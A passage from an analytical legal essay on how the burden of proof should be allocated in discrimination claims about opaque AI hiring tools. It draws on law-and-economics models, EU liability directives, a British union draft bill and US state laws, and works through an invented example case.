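Housing claims show a similar decline. Seicshnaydre (2013), in *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?*, found 92 federal appeals that considered disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act between 1974 and mid-2013. Claimants got favourable decisions in 18 of them: all three from the 1970s, 7 of 15 from the 1980s, 3 of 23 from the 1990s and 5 of 51 since 2000. The Congressional Research Service, in *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act*, said that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities* might make successful claims rarer still. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that courts have since used the decision's causation requirement to demand a direct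 link between a policy and the disparity. The tenant-screening company CoreLogic won on that ground.

### Why win rates can mislead

A win rate covers only the disputes that reached a decision. People decide whether to sue, and both sides decide whether to settle, partly by predicting who would win. Shifting the burden of proof changes those predictions, so it changes which cases reach a judge.

Suppose that 1,000 rejected applicants in some country have grounds for a claim, and that the country introduces burden shifting. The figures are invented.

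| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who sue | 100 | 200 |
| Settle | 40 | 110 |
| Get a decision | 60 | 90 |
| Win | 18 | 18 |
| Win rate | 30% | 20% |
| Get a settlement or win | 58 | 128 |

More people sue because they have a better chance, and employers settle more of the strong claims because they are more likely to lose them. The remaining claims are weaker on average, so the win rate falls by a third, even though more than twice as many people get something. With different figures, a rule that harmed claimants could raise the win rate by discouraging everyone without overwhelming evidence from suing.

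In American employment cases, Parker (2012) found that claimants who went to trial were more likely to win after the 1991 Act broadened their right to a jury than before it. But people were filing fewer cases, and a smaller percentage of those cases reached trial, so she warns that the share of all claimants who won may not have risen.

Researchers disagree about how much the missing settlements matter. Selmi thinks including them would not change his conclusion, because claimants did so badly in cases that weren't about tests that employers had little reason to settle. He accepts that employers may have settled test cases more readily, since the law on tests was clearer and more favourable to claimants. An AI screening tool is more like a test than a manager's judgment, so his low overall success rate may understate how often claims about such tools would succeed. Seicshnaydre notes that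 the settled housing cases may be the ones with the strongest evidence of disparity.

Many claims also fail for reasons that shifting the burden of proof would not change. In *Justice obtained?*, William, Pauksztat and Corby analysed every disability discrimination judgment by employment tribunals in England and Wales from 2015 to 2017. Most claims failed, partly because of strict time limits and the complicated legal test of who counts as disabled. A newer study, *Age discrimination in employment tribunal judgments*, found that tribunals were striking out more age claims because they were late or because, between 2021 and 2023, the claimant had stopped pursuing them.

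### What carries over to AI decisions

In the British cases where the rule mattered, the claimants already had some evidence. Mr Matier, who sued a Northern Irish garage firm, said that someone there had told him there was no point applying at his age. He immediately told a friend who was waiting outside, and a job centre adviser wrote down his account. He won £3,000. The rejected applicant in the invented case has only an email, so on this evidence shifting the burden would not help her unless she could first get the pass rates.

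Britain once had a procedure for workers to seek information from an employer before suing. They could send a list of questions, and a tribunal could draw an inference from silence or an evasive answer. The government abolished the procedure because it considered it too demanding for employers. Blackham would revive it with a short standard form, and thinks measures that give claimants information are at least as important as shifting the burden of proof.

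If the applicant did get the pass rates, the burden might matter more than it does in an ordinary case. According to the British lawyer, the burden has little effect because tribunals usually form a view once they have heard everyone. They can watch a manager answer questions and decide whether to believe her. A tribunal can't do this with a model, and the experts may disagree about a test with a wide margin of error. Such cases would resemble *Carr*, in which the judge could not choose between two accounts and the burden decided the result.

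No one can question a model about its motives, which could also make an employer's task easier or harder depending on what the court asks. Under the narrow Australian approach, a manager could truthfully say that she followed the tool's score and never thought about the applicant's sex. If the court treated her as the decision-maker, that might be enough, and the employer would benefit from her not knowing how the tool works. Under the British rule, the employer would need evidence about the tool itself, because the manager's honest account would not show whether sex had affected the score.

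Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in 2023 that this evidence may be easier to get from an algorithm than from a person, because automated decisions leave traces. Blackham thinks this is too optimistic, since not all algorithms are designed to be transparent. Her objection is weaker where an expert can rerun the version of the tool that made the decision.

Blackham's interviewees said that educated and articulate claimants do better when a case depends on one person's word against another's. Testing the tool would also reduce that advantage, because statistical evidence does not depend on how well a claimant speaks. But she would need an expert to help her, and £3,000 would not pay for much of an expert's time.

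The history of American employment tests suggests that any early advantage for claimants would shrink. If courts made employers justify their AI tools, employers without validation studies would lose or settle first, and others would then commission studies or buy tools that already had them. Claimants would win less often, partly because some tools had improved and partly because employers had become better at defending the rest. Researchers could not separate these two causes using the win rate alone.

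## On what grounds should the burden be placed?

There are five common reasons for placing the burden of proof on a party: it holds the evidence, it can produce the evidence more cheaply, it created the risk, a mistaken ruling against it would do less harm, or bearing the burden will make it behave better. When an opaque system made the decision, the first two reasons usually favour placing the burden on the deployer. The harm from mistaken rulings and the effect on behaviour are harder to judge.

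### The cost of proof

American taxpayers usually have to prove their income in tax court, even when the tax authority brings the case, because they have the records. A borrower who says she has repaid a debt has to prove it, because she can produce a receipt more easily than the lender can prove that she never paid. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) gives both examples and argues that courts can use the burden of production to make lawsuits cheaper.

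In their model, two sides dispute whether some event, X, happened, and both know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden pays to present the evidence only if it supports its case, and the other side presents nothing. The court starts with some initial information, Y. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, it should give the plaintiff the burden if:

prob(Y | X) × prob(X) × plaintiff's costs < prob(Y | ∼X) × prob(∼X) × defendant's costs

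Here prob(X) is how often X happens in general, prob(Y | X) is how likely the court would be to see Y if X had happened, and ∼X means X did not happen.

In the invented case, let X be the claim that the tool discriminated against women. Suppose that 10% of such tools discriminate in this way, and that proof would cost the applicant $30,000 and the employer $5,000. At first the court knows only that the tool rejected the applicant. The tool rejected 80% of women, and one that passed women as often as men would have rejected 70% of them.

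Suppose the court then learns the gap between men's and women's pass rates. Half of discriminatory tools might show a gap that large, but so might a tenth of fair ones, because male and female applicants can differ in experience.

| What the court knows (Y) | Left side | Right side | Who should have the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal | 0.8 × 0.1 × $30,000 = $2,400 | 0.7 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $3,150 | Applicant |
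| The two pass rates | 0.5 × 0.1 × $30,000 = $1,500 | 0.1 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $450 | Employer |

The result resembles burden shifting after a prima facie case, which Hay and Spier explain in the same way. But opacity makes proof more expensive for the applicant. If proof cost her $40,000, the left side of the first row would be $3,200, and the refusal alone would shift the burden.

The model omits much of what makes these cases difficult. The applicant does not know what the evidence shows, and the employer may not either. A court can also shift the cost of producing evidence without shifting the burden of proof. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case that Cen and colleagues discuss, the claimant wanted emails that the bank had stored on backup tapes. The court used a sample to judge how useful the emails were likely to be, then allowed the tapes to be restored and made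 her pay part of the cost.

### Mistakes and behaviour

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, would set the strength of evidence required by asking how much harmful conduct a given requirement would deter and how much harmless conduct it would discourage. The usual argument for the balance of probabilities is that a mistake against a defendant in a civil case is no worse than a mistake against a claimant. Kaplow finds this inadequate. A doctor deciding whether to operate would consider the benefits and dangers of surgery as well as whether the patient was more than 50% likely to be ill.

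Suppose an easier standard of proof led 10 employers to give up discriminatory tools, each of which saved the employer $10,000 but cost applicants $60,000. Society would gain $500,000. If the standard also scared 20 employers away from fair tools that saved them $10,000 each, society would lose $200,000, and the change would still be worthwhile. If it scared away 60, the loss would be $600,000, which is more than the gain. Kaplow discusses how strong the evidence must be rather than which side must supply it, but moving the burden involves the same trade-off.

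Putting the burden on an employer does not always make it more careful, as Gómez (2001) shows in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*. Suppose testing a tool costs $10,000 and reduces the chance of a $60,000 harm from 30% to 10%. Testing is worthwhile because it prevents $12,000 of expected harm. An employer that has to pay for harm it could have prevented will test if the claimant has the burden and can meet it. But if the employer has the burden, and proving that it tested costs $30,000, it does not test, because testing costs $10,000 plus a 10% chance of paying another $30,000, or $13,000 in total.

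In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) concludes more generally that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party has the burden of proof.

Gómez's result depends on the claimant being able to prove carelessness. If she cannot, an employer without the burden has no legal reason to test. It also depends on the cost of proof. If good records let the employer prove its testing for $2,000, testing would cost it $10,200, and it would test. So the behavioural argument for moving the burden is strongest when employers can cheaply document what they did and claimants can discover almost nothing.

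### Keep the burden on the claimant

Anyone who has been rejected can allege discrimination, and disproving the allegation may require an expert. Hay and Spier suppose that 90% of people obey the law and that proof costs plaintiffs 50% more than defendants. The plaintiff should then have the burden unless the initial evidence is more than six times as likely if the defendant broke the law as if the defendant obeyed it. In the invented case, a refusal is only 1.14 times as likely from a discriminatory tool as from a fair one, so under these assumptions a refusal alone would not shift the burden to the defendant.

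A defendant that bears the burden of proof will also pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence, so people can bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement. In the invented case, an innocent employer might pay up to $5,000 to settle one claim, and 320 women could bring claims. But a single set of tests would answer most of them, so the employer would have good reason to run the tests instead of paying each woman.

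The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion relies on the other main worry, that fear of liability will push employers towards quotas. Kim and Eisler consider the risk smaller with algorithms, because a court can measure and audit a model's results without second-guessing a manager's judgment. But measurement also makes quotas easier to meet. A developer can adjust a model until it passes exactly 26% of men and 26% of women, which would be hard to achieve by instructing a hundred managers.

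Employers are more tempted to use quotas when justifying a tool is expensive. If a validation study costs $200,000 and equalizing pass rates costs almost nothing, many employers will equalize pass rates. People who fear quotas could therefore support cheaper ways to justify a tool while leaving the burden on employers.

The case for keeping the burden on the claimant is strong when she has only an allegation, but much weaker once she knows the pass rates. Keeping the burden on her also does nothing to stop an employer from making sure she never learns them.

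### Move the burden when a party withholds evidence

Suppose the employer has a reliable test of its tool and knows that it will lose if nobody presents any evidence. If the employer stays silent, the court can infer that the test went badly. Hay and Spier point out that in such a case it does not matter whether the law requires 1% certainty or 99%, because the court can infer the result from the employer's silence.

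A rule based on this reasoning is appealing because it lets an honest employer avoid the burden by handing over what it has, and because it targets the problem that stops many claims early.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, claimants who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart counted regulators' findings and settlements of at least $50,000 as successes.

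These figures cannot show that access caused the success, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong cases are more likely to get past the early stages and obtain evidence. Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and claimants who can do that already have better cases than most.

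A refusal to disclose is also weak evidence when disclosure is expensive. A developer that fears losing a trade secret worth $40 million will refuse to disclose it in a $20,000 dispute, whether or not its model is fair. A court should infer less from that refusal than from an employer's refusal to count how many women passed, since counting would cost almost nothing and reveal no secret.

The refusal may also come from the developer. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that employers often cannot inspect the tools they use. A court could hold the developer's refusal against the employer, which would encourage employers to insist on access when they buy a tool. If the court did not, a company could protect itself by buying from a secretive developer.

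### Move the burden whenever the system is opaque

Some people think the burden should not depend on a company withholding information, because the company may have none to withhold. The law article *Impact Ipsa Loquitur* makes this point about consumer lending, where lenders may not understand their own tools. Its title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), the rule that some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. The article proposes that once a claimant raises an inference of disparate impact or predatory lending, the lender would have to present evidence that its algorithm is racially neutral and its lending fair.

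A stronger version would move the burden whenever an opaque system made the decision, without requiring an inference. The employer chose the system, profits from it and could have bought one it understood. The applicant had no say in any of this, and her cost of proof may be so high that she can never meet the burden. Hay and Spier's condition would then favour moving the burden, however weak her initial evidence.

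The comparison with accidents supports only the weaker version. Gómez describes a Spanish case in which a woman went into a Barcelona clinic for a bunion operation and died of tetanus a few days later. The Supreme Court granted her widower's claim because such a death does not normally follow from careful treatment. A refusal from an employer is different because most applicants for most jobs are refused. A large gap in pass rates is more like the tetanus death, although it can also have innocent causes.

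The stronger version would also treat decisions made by software more harshly than decisions made by people. A manager's judgment is opaque too, and harder to test. Employers could avoid the rule by letting managers decide again, and a rejected woman might then find discrimination harder to detect than if software had made the decision. If the law moved the burden for every opaque decision, including managers' decisions, nearly every rejected applicant could make the employer prove that it had not discriminated.

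### Make disparities visible first

Kim and Eisler think that the priority should be to detect disparities, because the existing law could deal with many of them if anyone knew about them. They propose three reforms:

- **Testers.** In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a tester who had received false information about available housing to sue, whether or not the tester intended to rent. Kim and Eisler would extend this to people who send invented applications to algorithms.
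- **Reporting.** Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report the results for each protected group.
- **Audits.** Regulators could demand the combined results, but not source code or trade secrets.

Stewart would give individuals a similar power. Before going to court, the rejected applicant could change details in her application and see whether the result changed, without access to the model.

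If the applicant lacked only the pass rates, these measures would help her more than a new burden rule. But the disparity could disappear from a report that combined vacancies. Suppose the employer used the tool for a second vacancy, for which it passed 80 of 400 men (20%) and 180 of 600 women (30%). A report that combined both vacancies would show 260 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women passing, even though her own vacancy had a ten-point gap.

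Visibility also does not determine what happens after someone finds a disparity. In six cases against online platforms in Stewart's survey, the claimants had full access to the evidence and still lost because American law gives platforms immunity. A hiring report could show the same gap every year, but unless the employer has to justify the gap, the applicant must still prove that it is unjustified.

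### A model that nobody can explain

These four approaches differ most when even its developer cannot explain the model's decisions. Suppose both companies have kept every record and cooperate fully. An expert changes the names on the applications and finds a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody can tell whether the model inferred the applicants' sex from other details, or why it gave the rejected applicant a low score.

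If she keeps the burden, she loses a claim that the tool rejected her because of her sex. She could still bring a disparate impact claim using the pass rates.

A rule against withholding evidence does not help her, because nobody has withheld any. She could not demand more access under the test that Cen and colleagues propose, because more access would not prove her case. The developer might benefit from never having studied its model, since it would have no embarrassing results to disclose. To prevent this, a court could treat a failure to run ordinary tests as withholding evidence.

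Reporting and audits would reveal the gap between 30% and 20%, and an outcome study might show whether high scorers did better work. But if the study was inconclusive, the court would still need a burden rule to decide the case.

If opacity moves the burden, the employer has to prove that sex played no part, and it cannot. It loses however carefully it behaved. This comes close to strict liability, under which someone pays for the harm an activity causes even if they were not at fault. Gómez criticises Spanish courts for treating the two as nearly the same. He argues that they suit opposite conditions, which he distinguishes with a ratio:

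prob(A | F) ÷ prob(A | ∼F)

If an accident is much more likely when the defendant is at fault than when the defendant is careful, the accident suggests fault, and it makes sense to ask the defendant for an explanation. If it is about equally likely either way, asking for proof of care achieves little. Strict liability may then be better, because the defendant has to consider whether to carry on the activity at all, and how much.

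An opaque model may belong in the second group if careful testing cannot reliably remove its bias. That would be a reason to openly make employers pay for the harm their models cause, instead of asking them for proof that nobody could provide.

The difference affects how much employers would owe. Under strict liability, a claimant must still show that the activity harmed her. Reversing the burden on whether sex played a part removes that requirement too. In the invented case, strict liability could limit compensation to the value of the 40 passes that women lost, but a presumption that the employer can never rebut would cover all 320 rejected women.

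Some would accept placing an impossible burden on those who use such a model. Parviainen, for example, accepts that her approach may rule out tools that employers cannot explain. Grozdanovski would object. *In Search of Effectiveness and Fairness in Proving Algorithmic Discrimination* (Vida, 2021) reports that he argued in a 2021 seminar that EU law is already unfair to respondents as well as ineffective for claimants.

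Defendants can sometimes meet a reversed burden, though. A court could accept repeated tests as proof that sex probably made no difference, even if nobody could explain the score. Reversal amounts to strict liability only if the court insists on an explanation or the tests leave too much doubt.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as how often hiring tools discriminate. In the calculation based on the refusal alone, the applicant had the burden because 10% of tools were assumed to discriminate. If the figure were 13%, the two sides of the condition would be $3,120 and $3,045, and the employer would have the burden. Nobody knows the real figure well enough to choose between 10% and 13%, so the calculation cannot justify a rule by itself.

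What employers would do if the burden moved is also a factual question. They might test their tools, adopt quotas, go back to having managers decide, or settle every claim. Researchers could also find out how often tests of a model's outputs miss a bias that someone later discovers by other means.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Kaplow's approach requires someone to decide how bad it is to lose a job because of one's sex, and how bad it is for a careful company to pay for something it did not do. People also disagree about whether a disparity is wrong in itself or only a sign of possible discrimination. Someone who thinks an applicant deserves a real chance to contest a decision will want her to have evidence even if it rarely changes the result. Stewart bases his proposal on that kind of fairness, because his figures cannot show that access would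 help people who now go without it.

The quota dispute is only partly about facts. Researchers could measure how often employers respond to liability by equalising pass rates. But people who agree on those measurements could still disagree about whether choosing a model because more women pass is itself discrimination.

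## How would the reforms divide the burden?

Most of the reforms would help the rejected applicant only once she had some evidence that the tool treats women worse. A bill drafted by British trade unions would shift the burden because an AI system made the decision. A proposal to make employers report their results would leave the burden where it is but give her the pass rates. The European Union's new product liability rules have the most detailed provisions on opaque systems, but they do not provide compensation for a refused job.

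### The Product Liability Directive

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, extends this to software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 8, 2026. An older system can also be covered if an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it after that date.

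The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Articles 9 and 10 help her in stages:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, but secrecy does not automatically defeat the request.
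2. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned.
3. If the defendant discloses everything and proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

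The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the defendant may have to compile the evidence it holds into new documents. A claimant should have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but not prove it, and she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case this difficult to prove.

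The third stage helps claimants more in countries with a higher standard of proof. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a product was defective. In a country that requires a high degree of probability, the claimant would normally lose, but under Article 10 she gets the presumption. In Ireland, where a claimant already wins if her case is more likely than not, the rule adds much less.

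A court cannot presume a defect from complexity alone, because the claimant must also show that a defect is likely. This answers an objection manufacturers could raise, that courts will presume defects routinely because almost any machine-learning product is complex. The EU's legislators chose this arrangement specifically to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

### Is a refused job damage?

The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Under its preamble, discrimination and pure economic loss are not in themselves grounds for a claim. The rejected applicant therefore cannot use the directive to recover the wages she would have earned, even if the tool was biased.

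She might try to claim for psychological harm, because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to mental health. If the refusal caused diagnosed depression, the directive would cover her treatment and any income she lost through illness. But she would have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court is unlikely to call a hiring tool unsafe because it ranks applicants unfairly.

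She would also have to sue the developer, because the employer is not a manufacturer unless it built the tool for its own use or substantially modified it. The developer could not reduce its liability to her by blaming the employer's settings. But she could not prove a defect just by pointing to a better product, which is roughly what a less discriminatory alternative is.

A member state cannot add discrimination to the directive's list, because states may not offer more or less protection than the directive does. They can provide compensation for discrimination under other laws, and a legislator could copy Articles 9 and 10 into those laws. The applicant would then need evidence that makes her claim plausible, such as a pair of matched test applications that got different results. The employer would have to compile the pass rates of 30% and 20%, and if it refused, the court would presume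 discrimination. In *Meister*, by contrast, the Court of Justice treated a refusal to disclose as only one factor that could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have covered her kind of case. It applied to claims for damages based on fault, meaning an intentional or careless breach of a duty, and let each country decide what damage to compensate. The Commission expected this could include violations of the right to non-discrimination. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) used discrimination in recruitment as its example of a claim the proposal would have made simpler.

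Article 3 covered access to evidence about high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools. A person who had not yet sued could ask the developer or deployer for relevant evidence. If the company refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, provided she had enough evidence to make a claim plausible. Once she had sued, a court could also order a company outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

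Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the duty concerned was directly intended to prevent that kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output led to the damage.

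The defendant could rebut the presumption. In a case about a high-risk system, the defendant could also prevent the presumption from applying by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation herself.

If the developer in the invented case had never checked its training data for bias, a check the AI Act will require, the applicant would have to prove that failure and that it probably affected her score. The court would then presume that it did affect her score. She could easily show that the score led to her refusal, because no recruiter was involved, but she would still have to prove what harm the refusal had caused her.

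The employer's choice of settings would let both the developer and the employer deny fault. When an expert reran the applications at the default settings, the gap between men and women shrank from ten percentage points to 2.5. The developer could argue that its training data had therefore made little difference. The employer could reply that it had followed the instructions and used an option the developer offered. Article 4 specified only two faults for deployers of high-risk systems, which were ignoring the instructions and feeding in irrelevant data. The preamble allowed claimants to rely on other legal duties, such as the duty not to discriminate, but the applicant would have to prove the discrimination first.

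For a claim against an employer, existing EU discrimination law is in some ways better for the claimant than the proposal. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault, and once the claimant has raised a presumption of discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The proposal would have helped her mainly in getting the evidence to raise that presumption and in suing the developer.

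### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission rejected a full reversal of the burden in 2022 because it feared that greater liability would hamper innovation. In the 233 responses to its public consultation, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported easing the burden, while businesses warned against shifting it completely. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the mildest option, with a review after five years to consider strict liability.

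The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw even this compromise because it foresaw no agreement. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October 6, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports.

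Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had argued that the directive was needed to prevent such differences. Both arguments are partly right, because the proposal set a common minimum but let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants and relied on national definitions of fault and damage. Without the directive, the national definitions remain and there is no common minimum.

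### What has been proposed since

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The study found neither the Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal sufficient, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*. It considered the proposal in its original form worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

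Under Bertolini's approach, the applicant would not have to prove fault or find out whether the settings or the model had caused the gap. She would still need evidence that the tool had harmed her, and the law would have to count a discriminatory refusal as harm. The main objection is that a careful company would have to pay for harm it could not have prevented. The study argues that one clear rule with one responsible company is more efficient and predictable than 27 national systems.

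The dispute revived in the autumn of 2026. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian member of the Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new approach. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission was still defending its decision on October 22, after lawmakers had called for the directive's revival. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about AI liability rules. It quotes a Green member who answered the innovation argument by saying of an exploding phone charger, "we never call it innovative".

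### The British unions' draft bill

In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill. The bill would give workers and job applicants a right to an explanation of high-risk AI decisions and to a human review. It would also reverse the burden of proof in discrimination claims about those decisions. Section 136 of the Equality Act now requires claimants to first prove facts suggesting discrimination, and claimants in these cases would no longer have to do so.

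This reform would change the result for the rejected applicant more than any other discussed here. Once she showed that an AI system had refused her, the employer would have to prove that the refusal was not discriminatory. If neither side produced any more evidence, she would win, whereas Mr Efobi lost under current law with more evidence than she has.

The bill includes a defence for an employer that did not create or modify the system, audited it for discrimination and had safeguards against bias. This makes the reversal less severe. In the invented case, however, the employer changed the weight given to recent experience, and the bill's supporters and employers would probably disagree about whether that counts as modifying the system. If it does not, an employer with a good audit could escape liability even if the tool rejected the applicant because of her sex.

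The main objections are to any rule that shifts the burden of proof for every opaque decision. All 740 rejected applicants could bring claims, though one set of tests would be enough to answer most of them. Employers could also avoid the rule by letting managers decide instead.

The bill was a campaign document, and Parliament has not enacted it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, while requiring organisations to tell people about significant ones and let them contest the result.

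### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI discrimination in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so the rejected applicant could not have sued under it.

Under the law, a court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had followed the required steps, which included a risk management programme and impact assessments. The attorney general would then have to prove otherwise. An employer with complete paperwork and a ten-point gap would therefore start in a strong position. Supporters could reply that the presumption gave companies a reason to look for disparities.

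Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, objecting that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. His objection also applies to disparate impact law, which has regulated results regardless of intent since *Griggs*. The legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

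The replacement drops the general duty of care. It focuses on telling people that an automated system helped make an important decision, explaining unfavourable results, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review. The applicant would learn that a tool had rejected her, which she cannot tell from her email. If she then claimed discrimination, the burden of proof would be the same as before.

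### California, Illinois and New Jersey

California changed its employment discrimination rules in October 2025 to cover automated decision systems. The rules do not change the basic division of the burden, but they affect the evidence each side will have. Employers must keep applications and data from automated systems for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. The rules also cover agents that perform an employer's traditional functions, such as screening applicants, which supports claims like Mobley's against Workday.

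In California, an employer that deleted the tool's scores after 90 days would break the rules. If it had never tested the tool, the applicant could use that against it, although she would still have to prove the disparity. Employers might object that a test that finds a ten-point gap gives the applicant the evidence she needs, but avoiding tests for this reason is also a risk.

An Illinois law quoted by Kim and Eisler makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". A claimant therefore does not have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

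New Jersey's detailed disparate impact rules, adopted in December 2025, list automated hiring tools among the practices that can have a disparate impact. In employment cases, the rules divide the burden in the same three steps as Title VII, except that the employer must prove its practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.

The rules would hardly change the invented case if federal law stayed as it is. They would matter more if federal courts adopted the Justice Department's view that employers need only a rational reason. The applicant could then sue under state law and keep the burden on the employer. But the constitutional objection would still apply, because the Constitution also restricts state governments.

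### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funds from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. In the order, the administration singled out Colorado, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects.

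An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and the court must rely on a federal statute or the Constitution. Title VII is a poor basis for challenging the New Jersey or California rules, since it expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. But a federal statute that pre-empted all state regulation of AI might leave general discrimination law alone and remove duties that apply only to AI, such as Colorado's notices. The applicant would still have her claim, but without a notice she might never learn of it.

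Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of AI rules, and the applicant's employer might well recruit in several states. But most of the burden rules that would help her are in ordinary discrimination law, which already varies by state and applies to human decisions too.

By contrast, a House Democrat circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

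### Presuming fault from impact alone

Of the scholars' proposals, *Impact Ipsa Loquitur* is closest to existing disparate impact law. It concerns consumer loans, where the harm is often a high price rather than a refusal. Suppose a lender's algorithm approves men and women equally often but offers men loans at 6% interest and women at 8%. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the disparity. Under the proposal, the difference in interest rates would be enough to require the lender to respond.

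The lender would have to show that its loans are fair as well as neutral. The fairness requirement comes from consumer protection laws against unfair and abusive practices, and it covers an algorithm that treats every group alike but exploits all of them. In one lawsuit the article discusses, regulators alleged that a car lender used an algorithm to predict how much it could collect from each borrower, including by repossessing and auctioning the car. Such a lender could profit from loans that borrowers could not repay.

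The duty to show neutrality would do little for a job applicant. An American employer whose practice has a disparate impact must already persuade the court that the practice is justified. In accident law, the rule that inspired the article's title often shifts only the burden of producing evidence, so copying it into Title VII could weaken the applicant's position. The fairness requirement might help her if the law treated an arbitrary hiring criterion as unfair in itself, but the article does not extend its argument to employment.

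The main objection comes from *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court required claimants to prove that a defendant's policy caused the disparity. Women might, for example, get worse terms because of income differences that the lender did not create. The article replies that past discrimination in lending makes it especially hard to separate the causes. It compares this to accidents with several possible causes, where courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants. The proposal also depended on regulators, and in November 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules.

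### Negligence with a reversed burden

*Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Páez, 2021) would treat bias in hiring algorithms as a failure to take care. Normally a claimant in a negligence case must show that the defendant could have foreseen and prevented the harm. This is difficult with an opaque model. If nobody understands how it works, the employer can say that nobody could have foreseen the bias.

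Páez answers that bias in hiring algorithms is now so well documented that employers should expect it. He cites Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool and a study of more than 855,000 candidates on three résumé search sites. The study found that the rankings disadvantaged women as a group, although the effect on individuals was small. An employer would therefore have a duty to take precautions. The claimant would only have to show that the employer had taken none, and the employer would have to present evidence of its efforts.

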